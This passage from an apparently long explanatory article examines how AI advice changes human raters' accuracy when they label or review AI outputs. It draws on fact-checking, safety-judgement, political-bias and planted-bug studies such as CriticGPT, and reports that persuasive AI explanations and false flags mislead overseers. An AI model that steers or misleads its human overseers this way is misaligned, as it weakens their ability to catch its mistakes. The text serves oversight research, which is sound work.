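| Both wrong | 4.8% | 6.6% |

Now imagine a perfect selector, which picks the correct label whenever either the rater or the assistant has it. It fails only when both are wrong. With unaided raters, its accuracy is the assistant's accuracy plus the opportunity, and also the rater's accuracy plus the risk:

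88.0% + 7.2% = 95.2%

73.2% + 22.0% = 95.2%

The selector therefore beats the assistant by Ω and the rater by R. Its advantage over the better of the two is the smaller of Ω and R, which is 7.2 points in this example. In Shi and colleagues' data, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5% for unaided groups and a model that was 65.3% accurate. A perfect selector would have reached 78.0%, which is 12.7 points better than the model.

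Assistance shrinks both shares. The risk falls by pG, which is 8.8 points in the example, and the opportunity falls by (1 − p)L, which is 1.8 points. Raters become 7 points more accurate, but a perfect selector's accuracy drops from 95.2% to 93.4%. The selector doesn't benefit from the gain because it could already take the correct label from the assistant on those items, so only the loss changes its accuracy. Assistance can therefore help if the rater's label is final but hurt if the developer plans to combine that label with the assistant's.

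No real selector is perfect, and a mediocre one can do worse than the assistant alone. Suppose a selector picks the unaided rater on 60% of the items where only the rater is right and on 30% of those where only the assistant is right. It corrects 0.6 × 7.2 = 4.3 points of error and introduces 0.3 × 22.0 = 6.6. Because the risk is about three times the opportunity, the selector breaks even only if it is more than three times as likely to pick the rater when only the rater is right as when only the assistant is right. Assistance changes this trade-off because it cuts the risk by more than the opportunity. Although a perfect selector does worse with assisted raters, a crude one might therefore do better with them.

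Two accurate sources are of little use to each other if they get the same items wrong. Shi and colleagues measure this overlap as "excess joint error", the share of items both get wrong minus the share expected if their errors were unrelated. In the example, unaided raters are wrong on 26.8% of items and the assistant on 12%, so both would be wrong on 3.2% if their errors were unrelated. Both are actually wrong on 4.8%, an excess of 1.6 points. In the assisted arm, the excess is 4.2 points, although raters make fewer mistakes overall. When both arms are compared with the same assistant, the excess always grows by p(1 − p)(G + L). The sum of the gain and the loss, which is also the interaction in the linear model, therefore measures how much more closely raters' successes and failures follow the assistant's with assistance than without it.

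### Recording a first answer

Suppose instead that the invented results came from a before-and-after study, in which each rater answered alone and then again with the advice. On the assistant-right items, raters were wrong at first on 110 and switched to the correct advice on 44 of those (40%). On the assistant-wrong items, they were right at first on 36 and switched to the wrong advice on 9 of those (25%).

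Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned these counts into two measures that many later studies have adopted:

relative AI reliance = cases where a wrong first answer met correct advice and the final answer was right ÷ all cases where a wrong first answer met correct advice

relative self-reliance = cases where a correct first answer met wrong advice and the final answer was right ÷ all cases where a correct first answer met wrong advice

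In the example, relative AI reliance is 40% and relative self-reliance is 75%. With two labels, the rate of adopting wrong advice is one minus relative self-reliance. With three or more, a rater can also switch from a correct answer to a wrong one that the assistant didn't suggest, which lowers relative self-reliance without raising that rate.

Both measures leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, since these don't show whether the rater relied on the assistant. Schemmer and colleagues also think it matters ethically whether an AI's advice caused a person's mistake or the person would have made it anyway. In the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 of the 22 studies collected a first answer, and 10 reported relative AI reliance.

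Switching rates can give a very different impression from the gain and the loss. In the invented study, raters adopted correct advice at a higher rate than wrong advice, even though the loss is larger than the gain, which might suggest that they are easier to mislead than to correct. The loss is larger because raters began with the right answer on 60% of the assistant-wrong items, where switching could make them less accurate, but began with the wrong answer on only 25% of the assistant-right items, where switching could make them more accurate.

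The two rates need to be read together. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Those who got advice without explanations adopted 29.6% of the correct advice that contradicted a wrong answer (their relative AI reliance) and 28.1% of the wrong advice that contradicted a correct answer. Their relative self-reliance was therefore 71.9%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. But it came mostly from a reluctance to switch at all, since people switched about equally often whether the advice was right or wrong.

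Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for separating a person's ability to distinguish two cases from a general leaning towards one response. They convert each switching rate to a z-score (its position on a normal curve) and subtract one from the other. For rates of 40% and 25%, this gives −0.25 − (−0.67) = 0.42. A result of zero would mean no ability to tell good advice from bad. In the hotel experiment, the result for people without explanations is only 0.04.

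An interface that only makes raters more willing to switch might raise the invented rates from 40% and 25% to 60% and 43%. The gain would grow from 10 points to 15 and the loss from 15 points to 26, but raters' ability to tell good advice from bad would still be 0.42. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between the loss from following advice too often or too seldom and the loss from failing to tell when to follow it. Telling raters to trust the assistant more or less can reduce only the first kind of loss.

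Some studies report only a "switch fraction", which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the system's answer. In the example, it is 53 out of 146, or 36%. Like the rate of agreement, it combines corrections and new mistakes.

Researchers can estimate switching rates without recording a first answer. Berger and colleagues did so for datasets in which separate groups worked with and without AI. For each case, they divided the shift towards the AI's answer by the share of unaided people who gave a different answer. In the invented table, this gives 10/25 = 40% and 15/60 = 25%, as before. However, they set the rate to zero whenever the group with AI chose the AI's answer less often than the unaided group did. With few ratings per case, this tends to inflate the estimates, because it removes chance shifts away from the AI's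 answer but keeps those towards it. Dividing the average shift across a whole slice by the average disagreement avoids that problem.

### What switching rates miss

Advice can lead raters to change their answers without adopting the assistant's answer. In the invented study, the rater's first answer and the assistant are both wrong on 24 items. Suppose the assistant's quotations lead raters to the correct label on 4 of these, despite its wrong verdict. Final accuracy on the assistant-wrong slice is then 31/60, and the loss is 8 points instead of 15. Relative self-reliance is still 75%, because its calculation excludes these items. Schemmer and colleagues deliberately leave out such cases because they treat them as collaboration rather than reliance, but anyone measuring label accuracy has to count them.

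Advice can also change how carefully people look. A rater who sees the assistant's critique before reading a long program may check only the line it points to. If that line is harmless and the real bug is elsewhere, the assistant has caused a mistake, but the rater had no first answer to switch from. Asking for a first answer prevents this kind of mistake by having raters look for the bug before they see the critique, so a study that does so can't measure it.

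Committing to an answer first can also make people rely less on the AI's advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a radiology study, participants who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's conclusions were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

A comparison of separate arms includes every way the advice affects the label. Researchers can add a group that answers before and after seeing the advice to measure how much of the effect comes from people changing their minds. If the loss is much larger when raters see the advice from the start, they are probably looking less carefully or holding less firmly to their own view. Telling those two apart would take further evidence, such as a record of which lines or sources each rater opened.

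### Majority votes

Labelling projects often collect several ratings per item and take the majority. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The improvement depends on the other two raters being right when one is wrong. Suppose an assistant persuades all three of the same wrong answer on 10% of the items, and nothing else changes. The vote is then wrong on all of those items, and its accuracy falls to 0.9 × 78.4%, or 70.6%. Extra raters would improve the vote on the other 90% of items, but if the assistant also persuades them of the wrong answer on the same 10%, accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

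Even unaided raters share some mistakes, because some items are hard for everyone. In Jain and colleagues' first wave, voting raised accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. If five raters were each 75.1% accurate and made mistakes independently, their majority would be correct about 90% of the time.

Voting can also make the loss larger. When raters are right less than half the time, as the assisted raters in the invented study are on assistant-wrong items, a majority vote is usually even less accurate than one rater. If three raters labelled each item in that study and made independent mistakes within each slice, the results would be:

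| | Unaided, one rater | Assisted, one rater | Unaided, vote of three | Assisted, vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 75% | 85% | 84.4% | 93.9% |
| Assistant wrong | 60% | 45% | 64.8% | 42.5% |

The loss grows from 15 points to 22, while the gain shrinks slightly and the net effect drops from 7 points to 5.7. Real raters don't make independent mistakes, so a study should calculate these figures from its own data, by repeatedly drawing three ratings per item from each arm and scoring the votes on each slice. Shi and colleagues emphasise slice accuracies based on votes of three, while those of Jain and colleagues are based on single ratings, so the sizes of their losses are not directly comparable.

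Giving an assistant a single vote of its own stops it from swaying several votes at once. In the procedure that Berger and colleagues test, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without advice. For two-choice items, this is a majority vote of two people and an AI. No one can copy the AI's mistakes, but both people have to be right to overrule it. With the invented study's unaided raters, they would both be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the assistant's mistakes, fewer than the 42.5% that three assisted raters would catch.

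## What the split has shown in labelling studies

Researchers studying fact-checking, safety judgements, specialist questions and political news have split rater accuracy by whether the AI was right. In most cases, help that raised raters' accuracy where the AI was right lowered it by about as much, or more, where the AI was wrong. The clearest exception is help that gives raters evidence but no conclusion, though so far that result comes from one study.

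### Evidence with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of different forms of help. In their second wave of experiments, they divided a pool of online workers into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked alone, eight saw different parts of the same AI fact-check, and one saw two fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of these, which made it less accurate than the raters. The researchers warned raters in the instructions that the AI's output could be misleading.

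| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| The same, plus a confidence score | 84% | about 46% | about 69% |
| Two opposing fact-checks (debate) | about 69% | about 59% | 64.9% |

(The figures marked "about" are estimates from the paper's regression coefficients and overall accuracies.)

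Raters who saw quotations, reasoning and verdicts made half as many mistakes as unaided raters where the AI was right, the largest gain in the experiment. They also had the largest loss where the AI was wrong, mislabelling most of those sentences, whereas unaided raters got most of them right. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was not significantly higher than without help.

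Search results and quotations alone raised accuracy by 8 points where the AI was right and did not lower it where the AI was wrong. The accuracies in these two cases are consistent with the paper's overall figure, since 0.605 × 79.3 + 0.395 × 64.0 = 73.3. The appendix gives 67.3% for unaided raters, which confirms that the chart caption is wrong and that the evidence improved overall accuracy by 6 points rather than 4.

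The AI's selection of quotations seems to matter. Raters who saw its search results without the quotations did no better than unaided raters on either slice, perhaps because raters could run similar searches themselves.

Hiding the AI's verdict may not be enough to prevent a loss of accuracy where the AI is wrong, because an explanation of why a claim is false reveals the verdict even without the word "inaccurate". Some groups saw the AI's reasoning about each claim but no verdicts. They became significantly more accurate where the AI was right. Their accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points where it was wrong, although this fall was not significant.

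The case for showing only evidence is promising but not yet strong. The overall improvement from evidence has a p-value of 0.023, but the experiment compared nine forms of help with one unaided group. Even if none of them had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be up to one in five. Evidence did significantly better than either debate or a bare verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than the other six forms of help. The finding that evidence did no harm when the AI was wrong comes from about 110 sentences. Judging by the standard errors elsewhere in the same analysis, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to an improvement of about 11.

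Jain and colleagues also tested whether money would make people more careful, by offering a bonus equal to the hourly rate to anyone who reached 80% accuracy. Among unaided raters, the bonus raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes from 61.4% to 67.1%, a barely significant difference. Raters who were offered the bonus and saw reasoning and verdicts were only roughly 40% accurate on those sentences, so they fell further below unaided raters than they did without the bonus. With the bonus, raters who saw only evidence did not significantly outperform unaided ones (72.4% against 68.9%). The assisted bonus groups worked a week later than the unaided one, so these comparisons are less reliable than the main ones.

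Raters took longer per sentence with every form of assistance than without it, and they took longest when they saw only search results.

### What practice changed

The benefit of evidence did not last into a third wave, for which Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters. By then the raters had done more fact-checking, some of it for other teams, and unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7%. The researchers ran four groups of about 470 people each at the same time: one unaided, one with evidence only, and two with reasoning and verdicts. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest output, with verdicts and confidence, now lowered accuracy by 4 points.

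Part of this reversal is simple arithmetic. A rater who makes fewer mistakes has fewer for the assistant to correct and more correct answers for it to spoil. In the second wave, the fullest output removed about 44% of raters' errors where the AI was right and about 25% of their correct answers where it was wrong. Suppose those two rates stay the same while unaided accuracy rises by 7 points on both slices:

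gain: 0.44 × 22 ≈ 10 points (previously 13)

loss: 0.25 × 68 ≈ 17 points (previously 15 to 16)

net effect: 0.605 × 10 − 0.395 × 17 ≈ −1 point (previously about +2)

Better raters alone would therefore turn a small benefit into a small harm. The measured harm was 4 points, so better raters account for a little under half of the change. Chance may explain some of the rest.

By the same arithmetic, evidence should still have added 4 or 5 points, yet its benefit largely disappeared. Practised raters may have become good enough at searching to find the same pages themselves. Jain and colleagues report only overall accuracy for these groups, so it isn't clear whether the gain shrank, a loss appeared, or both. They also didn't assign anyone to practise, so the people who came back for more work may have been better raters to begin with.

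The results of testing an assistant on new recruits can therefore go out of date, because the people who do most of the labelling will soon be experienced and may benefit less from the same help.

### Lists of answers and subtasks

Many safety judgements require more than finding the right source, which is usually enough to fact-check a sentence. Shi and colleagues tested two forms of help on a much wider range of safety judgements, collecting 35,613 ratings from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters judged, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a task, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred.

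One form of help was a list of up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the list and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from defaulting to its top answer. In the other form, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Three people rated each item in each arm, and the results below use their majority answer.

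| | List of answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model was right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| Where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, so the net effect is 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8 points, which matches the reported figure. The same calculation gives +2.0 points for subtasks. Subtasks therefore look like a modest success on average accuracy, although groups of raters who had them corrected 40% fewer of the model's mistakes.

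The sizes of the gain and loss depend on how the researchers combine the answers. When they scored raters individually and gave all eight datasets equal weight, the gain was 10.7 points and the loss 12.6 with the list of answers, and the gain was 17.5 and the loss 10.8 with the subtasks. Majority votes can enlarge a loss, and equal weighting gives a dataset of 120 items as much influence as one of 1,227. But the loss is more than 10 points for both forms of help under both ways of scoring.

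Shuffling the answers did little to stop raters from adopting the model's preferred one. Shi and colleagues examined cases where the model's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was correct. Of the raters who picked an answer from the list, only 11% chose the correct one on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about preferred replies. Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would have done far better. The rationales may have revealed which answer the model preferred. In one example, the rationale for the wrong answer included praise for a "more complete and nuanced introduction".

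Splitting a judgement into subtasks doesn't make it more independent if the model completes most of them. In "iterative subtask delegation", raters had less to do than the name suggests. On the cultural questions, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. In one session, every rater received questions, such as which reply was more empathetic, already answered in favour of the same reply. All three chose that reply, which was wrong, while all three unaided raters chose correctly.

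The effects also varied widely between tasks. Both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when the law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently. Unaided raters did badly on these questions and the models did fairly well, so following the models helped. On deception questions, the list of answers lowered accuracy by 6.2 points. On questions that needed a web search, which the assistant could not do, it lowered accuracy by 26.3 points.

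On the household robot tasks, unaided raters correctly rejected unsafe detailed plans 89.7% of the time. That fell to 81.2% with the list of answers and 84.9% with the subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Raters seem to have picked up some of Sonnet's tendency to approve too much. On tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, unaided groups refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they accepted. For a developer who employs people to catch unsafe behaviour, approving an unsafe plan is worse than refusing a safe one, but an accuracy figure counts both errors equally.

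Raters sometimes followed bad advice even when they were unsure of the answer. In another example, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and told its manager about the tips. The reference label was "not deceptive", and all three unaided raters chose it, with confidence ratings of 75%, 75% and 50%. Three other raters saw a list on which the model favoured "deceptive", and all three chose that answer, with confidence ratings of 50%, 25% and 50%.

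All these differences are observational, which matters most for individual tasks, where a few people can shift the result. On the robot tasks, 11 people gave all 1,920 unaided ratings, while 43 people gave ratings with subtasks. If those 11 were unusually cautious, help would appear to make raters more lenient. The comparison between the two forms of help is even weaker because each used a different model, and the researchers lacked the resources to test both methods with both models.

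### Longer explanations

If raters follow an explanation because it persuades them, a longer one should have more influence, whether or not the AI is right. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, tested two lengths on a subjective task. In their study, 124 online workers classified short extracts from American news articles as left, centre or right. Each worker labelled three extracts alone, then labelled them again after seeing a label from GPT-4o with an explanation. Half got a one-sentence explanation and half got three bullet points.

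The reference label for each article was its publisher's political rating on the media-rating site AllSides. That rating may not fit the article itself, because a left-leaning outlet can publish a neutral report, and the extracts averaged only 77 words. Two trained annotators who labelled the 60 articles independently matched the publisher's rating 90% and 82% of the time.

GPT-4o's label matched the reference label in 49% of the 372 judgements. In those cases, participants agreed with the reference label 68% of the time before seeing GPT-4o's advice and 76% afterwards. When GPT-4o's label differed from the reference, their agreement fell from 26% to 18%. Overall agreement stayed at 47% because 19 labels moved towards the reference and 19 moved away from it. Judging by the average alone, the advice would seem to have had no effect.

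The counts for each length of explanation show where those changes came from.

| | One sentence | Three bullet points |
|---|---|---|
| AI matched the reference: participants' agreement | 56 → 60 of 87 | 69 → 80 of 97 |
| AI diverged from it: participants' agreement | 23 → 19 of 99 | 25 → 14 of 89 |
| Gain | 4.6 points | 11.3 points |
| Loss | 4.0 points | 12.4 points |

Longer explanations made both effects about two and a half to three times as large. They made participants more willing to switch to GPT-4o's label but no better at judging when they should. Among participants who initially disagreed with GPT-4o, 42% adopted its label after a longer explanation, compared with 15% after a short one.

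Their confidence followed the same pattern, rising by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale when the AI matched the reference label and by 0.45 when it did not. A project therefore could not use this rise to find doubtful labels. Low confidence is not a dependable sign of deference either, because these raters became more confident as they followed the AI, unlike the three who judged the trading agent.

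The study is small, with only 51 changed labels. GPT-4o also gave different labels for the two lengths of explanation on 8 of the 60 articles, though leaving those articles out did not remove the effect on switching. The reference label is a larger problem, because where GPT-4o disagreed with it, participants had agreed with it only 26% of the time before seeing any advice, less than the one in three expected from guessing. This suggests that many of those extracts didn't read like the publisher's usual politics, so some of the measured loss may be people moving towards a reasonable reading of the text. The study is better evidence that explanations move people towards the AI's label than that they make people's labels less accurate.

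### Research after seeing the answer

Letting raters check the AI's answer against outside sources didn't work well in a study by Recchia and colleagues. The 106 participants answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct at the start, after reading GPT-4's answer, and after researching online.

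On average, participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. Their written explanations suggest that this happened because many treated a failure to find a contradiction as support. One participant, who ended up more confident in a wrong answer, had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". In a specialised field, a non-expert may fail to find a contradiction because they don't know what to look for.

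In an exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that participants moved towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. But participants still moved towards its wrong answers, and their final accuracy of 73% to 74% was no better than the AI's 75%.

Half of the participants also received the AI-written research guidelines. They moved as far towards wrong answers as the others did, but less far towards correct ones. The guidelines seem to have made people more hesitant in general, which reduced the benefit of good advice but did not protect them from bad advice. Because the experiment had no unaided group, it can show only that research failed to undo the AI's influence.

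Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 conversations between people and a language model about factual questions, taken from the more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they got it wrong. Each extra message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and participants did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

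This fits the idea that people answered what they already knew and otherwise deferred to the model, but doesn't prove it. People also ask more about questions they find hard, so long conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if each message helped. On a reading task, the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy. Participants had five minutes for a long story and could rarely know the answer in advance, so knowing some answers and deferring on the rest can't explain why they and the model did well together.

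These experiments used old models. The GPT-4 version in the main experiment dates from June 2023, and Bowman and colleagues published in 2022. A current model would make fewer mistakes on the same questions, but the remaining ones might be harder to catch. The habit of treating unsuccessful research as confirmation doesn't depend on a particular model, but these figures don't show how large the effect is today.

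### Arguments for both answers

Another possible remedy is to show raters the case for each answer. Jain and colleagues tried this with two opposing fact-checks. Where the AI was wrong, these raters were not significantly less accurate than unaided raters, whereas a single fact-check with verdicts lowered accuracy by about 16 points. But the opposing fact-checks did not improve accuracy where the AI was right, and these raters' overall accuracy of 64.9% was the lowest of the ten groups.

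Debate may have been at a disadvantage in this test because the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides, and because raters had to read twice as much text as in the next-longest form of help. Raters may have ignored the debate text, which would also explain why neither the gain nor the loss was significant.

Recchia and colleagues had a more favourable result in an earlier experiment with GPT-3.5. They gave each of 192 participants four difficult two-choice questions, chosen so that the model was right on three. Everyone could chat with the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments made participants significantly more accurate on the question the model got wrong, and their accuracy on the other three did not fall by a comparable amount. This result comes from an exploratory analysis. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and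 69% without them, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 75%.

The results of the two experiments are more consistent than they seem. Recchia and colleagues compared arguments for both answers with access to an ordinary chatbot, while Jain and colleagues compared them mainly with no help at all. In both experiments, people caught more of the AI's mistakes after reading both sides than after getting one-sided help. It is still unclear how much of the benefit of AI help they lose in exchange. Recchia and colleagues point to an experiment by Kenton and colleagues (2024) in which weaker language models were the judges. Two-sided arguments helped those judges where the model under review was wrong and hurt them where it was right.

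Some of the success in the GPT-3.5 experiment also came from the model contradicting itself. Participants got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's benchmark answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had argued for the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the correct answer from several replies, or both. These methods will not work on a model that gives the same wrong answer every time or defends it well.

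### Comparing the forms of help

Unaided accuracy varied widely between these studies, so the last two columns of the table divide the gain by raters' unaided error rate on items the AI got right, and the loss by their unaided accuracy on items it got wrong.

| Help | Study | Gain | Loss | Errors removed | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations | Jain and colleagues | 8 | −3 | 28% | none |
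| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | Jain and colleagues | 15 | 16 | 51% | 27% |
| Debate | Jain and colleagues | −2 | 3 | none | 5% |
| List of answers | Shi and colleagues | 7 | 16 | 31% | 44% |
| Subtasks | Shi and colleagues | 12 | 14 | 52% | 40% |
| One-sentence explanation | Wang and colleagues | 5 | 4 | 13% | 17% |
| Three-point explanation | Wang and colleagues | 11 | 12 | 39% | 44% |

(Gains and losses are in percentage points. The figures for Shi and colleagues use majority votes, and those for Wang and colleagues compare the same people before and after the advice.)

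Only search results and quotations produced a clear gain without a measurable loss in raters' ability to catch the AI's mistakes. The gain was about half of what reasoning and verdicts provided. Shortening the explanation also reduced the loss, but it reduced the gain by almost as much, so it may be no better than telling raters to trust the AI less.

It is unclear how far the advantage of evidence extends beyond fact-checking, because none of the other three studies had an arm with evidence and no answer. A quotation from a reliable website can settle whether a sentence is accurate, but not whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or which reply a user preferred. For those tasks, the nearest equivalent might be to highlight the relevant lines of a transcript without comment, though the choice of lines could give away the model's opinion.

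The evidence result also comes only from sentences on which the AI had low confidence. A model that is confidently wrong might select only quotations that support its verdict, and then hiding the verdict would not protect labellers from the mistake. Shi and colleagues suggest testing evidence-based help on these confident mistakes.

Majority votes partly explain why proportional losses were larger in Shi and colleagues' experiment. Other possible reasons are the more varied tasks, newer models that may have argued more persuasively, and differences between the groups of raters. Similar help has also had different effects. When Xu and colleagues showed raters a model's two most likely answers, accuracy on the model's mistakes rose slightly instead of falling. Their raters were seldom right without help, so the help could turn few correct answers into wrong ones.

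Rater skill probably matters in more than one way. People who know little about a subject have fewer correct answers for the AI to overturn, but they are also less able to notice its mistakes. Participants in the GPT-3.5 experiment began with 55% accuracy on two-choice questions, barely better than guessing. Jain and colleagues' practised raters began at 74%, and the fullest output made them less accurate. To separate the effect of skill from that of task difficulty, researchers would need to give novices and experienced raters the same items and the same help at the same time, with an unaided arm for each group. None of the four studies did this.

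## Testing raters with planted errors

The studies in the last section used mistakes that an AI happened to make and relied on reference labels to identify them. A researcher can instead plant an error by putting a known mistake into the item or the assistant's advice and recording it. If raters miss it, nobody has to argue about whether it was a mistake.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) show why planted errors help in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They asked people to list the faults in summaries of stories and articles, either alone or with a language model's critiques. People found fault with 54% of model-written summaries when they worked alone and 78% when they had critiques. The extra faults could have been real, or the critiques could have led people to object to good summaries. To find out, the researchers had some people write summaries with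 a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and note what it was. Others found that flaw 27% of the time when they worked alone and 45% of the time with critiques.

The people who had written the misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. The valid share hardly changed, at 73% without help and 71% with it, but people with help made more criticisms. These figures imply that invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 per summary to 0.39. Because all these summaries had a flaw, this part of the study couldn't show how often critiques turn people against a good summary.

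### Errors in the item and errors in the advice

Researchers can plant an error in the item itself, such as a bug in working code. The assistant then reviews the item as usual and either catches or misses the error, so the result depends on both how well the assistant finds errors and how raters respond to its review.

Researchers can test how raters respond to wrong advice by planting errors in it. They take items whose correct labels are certain and show the rater a wrong verdict or an invented fault. This gives them as many items with wrong advice as the study needs. If an unaided group labels the same items, the difference in accuracy between the groups is the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. But this method doesn't show how often a real assistant makes such mistakes, so it can't measure the net effect of assistance by itself.

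Planting errors in the advice also lets researchers choose the kind of mistake. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) starts with good human critiques of video captions and uses language models to add one type of error at a time. Two groups of raters can then receive advice that differs only in that error, provided the rest of the critique is unchanged.

Researchers who plant errors still need to check their test items. *BuggyMLE* (2026), a benchmark built by inserting bugs into machine-learning code, measures the effect of each change separately. Some changes have no effect on the program's performance and others can improve it, so a rater who passes one of these has not missed an error. Supposedly clean items can also contain errors that nobody planted. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) therefore audits the labels of existing pairs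 of correct and buggy programs before testing AI reviewers on them.

### The four-cell test

A complete test includes four kinds of items: flawed items that the assistant flags, flawed items that it misses, clean items that it passes, and clean items that it wrongly flags.

In an invented test, researchers plant a bug in 100 of 400 programs, and raters decide whether each program has a bug.

| | Programs | Right, unaided arm | Right, assisted arm |
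|---|---|---|---|
| Bug planted, assistant flags it | 70 | 35 | 56 |
| Bug planted, assistant misses it | 30 | 15 | 9 |
| No bug, assistant passes the program | 200 | 160 | 170 |
| No bug, assistant flags one anyway | 100 | 80 | 45 |
| All | 400 | 290 | 280 |

A test that used only the 100 flawed programs would show accuracy rising from 50% to 65%. But on the 300 clean programs, accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, mostly because raters believe the false flags. Over all 400 programs, it falls from 72.5% to about 70%.

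Flawed items alone can't reveal this problem because they reward suspicion. A rater who called every program buggy would score 100% on them. The overall result also depends on how common bugs are. Here, assistance adds 15 points on flawed programs and takes away 8.3 on clean ones, so it would raise accuracy only if more than about 36% of programs had bugs. If the test has a different mix from the real job, the four cells need reweighting to their natural shares. (Accuracy also treats a missed bug and a false alarm as equally bad, which they rarely are.)

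If raters are asked only whether a flawed program contains a bug, they can be right for the wrong reason. For example, if the assistant misses the planted bug but flags a harmless line, a rater who believes it will still correctly answer "contains a bug." Researchers can avoid crediting such answers by asking where the bug is and counting an answer as correct only if it identifies the planted bug or another that experts confirm.

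The clean cells matter because false flags are common. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five language models on correct and buggy programs and found that they often rejected correct code. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) found that models made incorrect suggestions for up to 24.8% of correct code blocks.

People can react strongly to an AI's mistakes. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in brain scans, with and without AI. The table covers scans on which the AI had falsely flagged an aneurysm.

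| Readers' experience | Rated "unremarkable" without AI | Rated "unremarkable" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The three groups were about equally good at recognising these scans as unremarkable without help, so the difference came from how they responded to the false flags. With 30 readings per group, the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. The scale had several levels of suspicion, so a reader who no longer called a scan unremarkable had not necessarily diagnosed an aneurysm.

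### OpenAI's CriticGPT study

OpenAI later planted errors in code on a much larger scale. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to write critiques. The study became the main template for testing AI critics with planted bugs.

OpenAI researchers started with answers that ChatGPT had written, mostly in Python. Contractors edited the code to insert subtle bugs and described each one as if they had just found it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. It did not strictly enforce this rule, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and AI critics to find.

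Contractors then scored critiques of the altered code. They saw four at a time, along with a description of the known bug, without knowing who or what had written each one. They rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the critique caught that bug, whether it missed any other clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, and whether it contained a "fake problem" (a bug that didn't exist). They also gave an overall rating. Contractors agreed significantly more often about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about its other qualities, and this higher agreement is the main practical advantage of planting bugs.

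CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent around 50 minutes on a review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know the relevant programming libraries and some of the bugs were very hard.

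To test people and CriticGPT together, the researchers pre-filled each contractor's review with CriticGPT's comments. The contractor could keep, edit or delete these comments and add others. Contractors often deleted comments but added them less often. The team results come from naturally occurring bugs that another contractor had already caught in ChatGPT's training data.

| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of serious problems | Nitpicks and invented bugs |
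|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

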